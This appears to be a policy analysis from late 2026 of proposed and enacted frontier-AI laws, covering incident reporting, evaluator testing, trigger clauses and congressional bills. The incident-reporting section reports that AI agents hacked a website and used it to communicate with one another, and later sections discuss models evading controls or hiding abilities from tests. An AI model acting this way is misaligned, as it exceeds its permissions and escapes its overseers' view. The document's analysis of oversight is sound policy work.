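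Developers bear most of the cost, which a law can adjust to their size. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. This spares small companies the heavier duties, but it would also spare a small company that built a dangerous model.

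If two developers use different tests, nobody can tell from their reports which model is more dangerous, even if both companies are honest. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this problem in its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. The blueprint calls for evaluations, comparable reports and audits, all of which rely on methods that do not yet exist. Somebody has to develop them before these requirements can work as intended.

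Developers are less able to satisfy a regulator with generalities when it can ask follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and other information. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials still have to know what to ask for, and after four months it is too early to judge whether these requests give the Commission information it could not get otherwise.

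### Incident reporting

Incident reports are evidence of harm in actual use and of how often developers' own controls fail. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), the public learned about this only in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The members of Congress who introduced AI bills in July presumably did not know about it.

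A duty to report within 15 days of discovery, backed by a serious penalty, might have brought the incident to officials' attention sooner. Penalties under the AI Kill Switch Act would reach $2 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reports, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million. But even a large fine won't make companies report an event that the law doesn't define as an incident, and the Kill Switch Act's definition may not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan planned to expand incident reporting in her revised FRONTIER Act.

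Writing a report costs a developer little compared with training a model, although admitting a failure may hurt its reputation. The government also has to pay officials to read the reports and investigate the serious ones. Those officials need to know how much the developer used its agents, because ten break-ins in a thousand runs would be alarming, while ten in ten million might point to a rare fault. The reports will also leave out any incidents that companies don't notice.

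### Testing by governments and outsiders

Testing can reduce uncertainty about what AI systems are capable of before anyone is hurt. In August 2026 George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill on AI systems that help to build their successors. It would have CAISI, the federal testing centre, test whether a frontier model can do AI research by itself. Evaluators could also ask developers how much of their AI-assisted work no human had reviewed. Whitesides said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on this, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Harrigan's office said participation would remain voluntary, so a developer that had handed most of its research to AI could decline to take part.

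Taxpayers fund government testers, but developers often pay private evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason to please them. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let developers pay evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would remove the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator who reports unfavorable ones might still lose the next contract. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to companies.

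Legislators also have to specify what outsiders will examine. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a developer has met its obligations, not what its model can do. A developer that follows a weak safety plan could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

### A trigger clause, step by step

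A trigger clause lets legislators agree on a response to a capability while they still disagree about whether AI will ever acquire it. Developers bear the burden of the response only if the capability appears, so a legislator who thinks it never will should expect the clause to impose little burden beyond the testing.

Anthropic's draft contains a fairly complete example. Suppose an outside evaluator notices that a model can break into the systems that control power stations. As CNA describes the draft, this would follow:

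1. The evaluator assesses whether the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's controls.
2. If the evaluator finds such a risk, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department decides whether it agrees and, if so, can ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
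4. If the judge orders a suspension, the developer has to comply.

The developer could dispute the first step for a long time. Suppose the model succeeds in 6 of 20 simulated attacks, a rate of 30%, and the evaluator considers any rate above 20% dangerous. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so the developer can reasonably object that the true rate may be below the limit. With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%, which would answer that objection. But more attempts would not show whether the simulated power station was as well defended as a real one. The 72 hours start only when the assessment is complete, so every request for another round of tests postpones the report.

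Even an undisputed test result would not settle the matter, because the draft requires an imminent risk of a certain amount of damage. That risk depends on who wants to attack, what they can access and how quickly defenders repair their systems. The judge would therefore have to resolve the uncertainty about harm that a trigger based on capability was supposed to avoid. The model could stay in use during the argument unless the judge orders a temporary halt.

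Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to convince a judge first. A supporter could answer that a company deserves a hearing before the government halts its main product.

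Drafters can reduce these delays by tying the duty to a result that a test can produce, fixing the number of attempts in advance, and stating what the developer must do while a dispute continues. For Astra, a clause that applied whenever a developer could not rule out a capability would have taken effect 25 days earlier than one that required a confirmed finding, but it would also have restricted the model for those 25 days even if Astra had turned out to be less capable.

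On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a simpler trigger, under which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, so there would be less to dispute, though the parties could still argue about which models counted as powerful. The wait would also delay safe models.

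### Sunset and review clauses

Uncertainty about the remedy is the hardest kind to reduce before a law takes effect. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and a review clause requires someone to report on how the rule is working. Both can prompt legislators to look at results, but only if somebody has collected them. A review mainly takes officials' time, while a sunset also leaves companies unsure which rules they will face.

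A sunset clause determines what happens if the legislature fails to act. Under the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the ban on state rules about building models would have lapsed after three years, so a deadlocked Congress would have returned power to the states. If a safety duty had the same clause, deadlock would free developers from it. Since Congress has passed so few AI laws, the choice of default could easily matter more than what the evidence shows after three years.

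J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the June draft would displace state protections and rely on federal testing and oversight frameworks that "do not yet exist", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Congress could meet this objection by delaying any preemption until federal testing is working.

A review also needs a way to change the law. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the law covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This protects developers from an overreaching official, but if researchers found dangerous models below the 10^26 threshold, the program might have to wait for Congress before including them.

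### SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals for regulating frontier developers. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service), and Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

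| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal use or release | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What the government learns | Safety frameworks, incidents and other information from developers | Independent monitors' findings on risk, if the bill follows Schiff's September proposal | Developers' safety information, a wider range of incidents, and how they use AI to build new models |
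| How the government can block a model | The commerce secretary can stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | By refusing the approval that a model needs before release | Through a power to stop dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
| When duties begin | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Hashim and colleagues give no date | Hashim and colleagues give no date |
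| Sponsors' parties | Two Democrats and a Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |

The proposals differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a model can't be sold until the government approves it, so the developer has to produce the missing evidence. Under FRONTIER, a model can presumably be sold unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Legislators would prefer FRONTIER if they want strong proof before restricting a company, and MONITOR if they want strong proof of safety.

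Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside every AI company before he introduced the bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he welcomed companies' interest in such monitors but wanted a law to require them. He also wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI and was not sure everyone in Congress had done the same.

SAFE goes well beyond gathering information. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain capability and require a specified amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models did something unintended that harmed other people. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy emphasised a more modest aim, that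 companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release.

Hashim and colleagues give the delay in SAFE as 18 months and call it the draft's biggest problem. The figure should be treated as provisional, because the sponsors' November statement gives no start dates and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. At the pace researchers measured from 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete would grow almost sixfold in 18 months.

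A new regulator would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, which the European Union did not have ready for its high-risk rules. But Congress could have the duties to report incidents and publish safety frameworks take effect within a few weeks, which would give the regulator real cases to use when designing its tests.

### Binding duties and voluntary ones

None of the three federal proposals is law, so in the United States the binding duties on frontier developers come mostly from the states.

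| Measure | Legal force | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: safety frameworks and incident reports | Binding | January 2026 |
| European Commission's requests for information | Binding | August 2026 |
| White House accord: external auditors | Voluntary | Deadline of December 31, 2026, for hiring them |
| New York's RAISE Act: transparency and reporting | Binding | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315: annual compliance audits | Binding | 2028 |
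| CAISI's tests of closed US models | Voluntary | Under way |

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Like the California bill that Newsom had vetoed, it combined a release ban with information duties.

Voluntary measures can move quickly, as the White House accord shows. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump in September, and it provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, the Associated Press reports. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then set the December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire their external auditors. If companies meet it, they will have outside auditors at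 least a year before Illinois requires an audit.

The deadline for hiring an auditor does not by itself determine which models the auditor may examine, whether the public sees the findings, or what happens if one is bad. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dismissed a critical auditor would probably face embarrassment but no fine.

A federal law could also have removed binding duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be federalised. If Congress had replaced those laws with federal duties that started 18 months later, it would have created a gap in the evidence when it most wanted more. The December proposals avoid this by keeping stronger state laws.

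### Flattering reports, missed abilities and false reassurance

Critics of information-producing laws argue that companies will report what makes them look good. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 partly supports this. It published its alarming finding about Astra but kept the hack of the German website quiet for weeks, so the public record depended on what it chose to disclose. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one against a legal duty with penalties for misleading answers. Employees can also correct a flattering report if the law protects whistleblowers, as Connecticut's new law does.

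Tests can miss dangerous abilities, which is a harder problem. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Irwin likewise reports that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models.

A clean test result is some evidence that a model is safe, and it is stronger evidence when the test rarely misses dangerous abilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test finds the ability 60% of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 9% (0.08 out of 0.88). If the test finds the ability 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. In the earlier example with a harm of 200, a rule was worth adopting if the chance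 of danger was above 2%, so only a clean result from the better test would justify dropping the rule. A law should therefore require testers to estimate how often their methods miss a known ability, for instance by trying them on models that researchers have trained to hide one.

The third objection is that reporting can take the place of protection. British ministers already cite their testing institute when members of Parliament ask about regulation, and a Congress that had passed a disclosure law might likewise consider the matter closed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control, so they would consider a superintelligence a disaster even if it were well documented. An emergency power like the one in SAFE partly answers the objection, because officials could act on a report without waiting for another law. It would help less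 with problems that build up too slowly to look like an emergency.

It is not yet known whether legislators will use the information. SB 53 has produced little public information so far, New York's law does not start until January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year after that, so there are few results for comparing the laws' designs.
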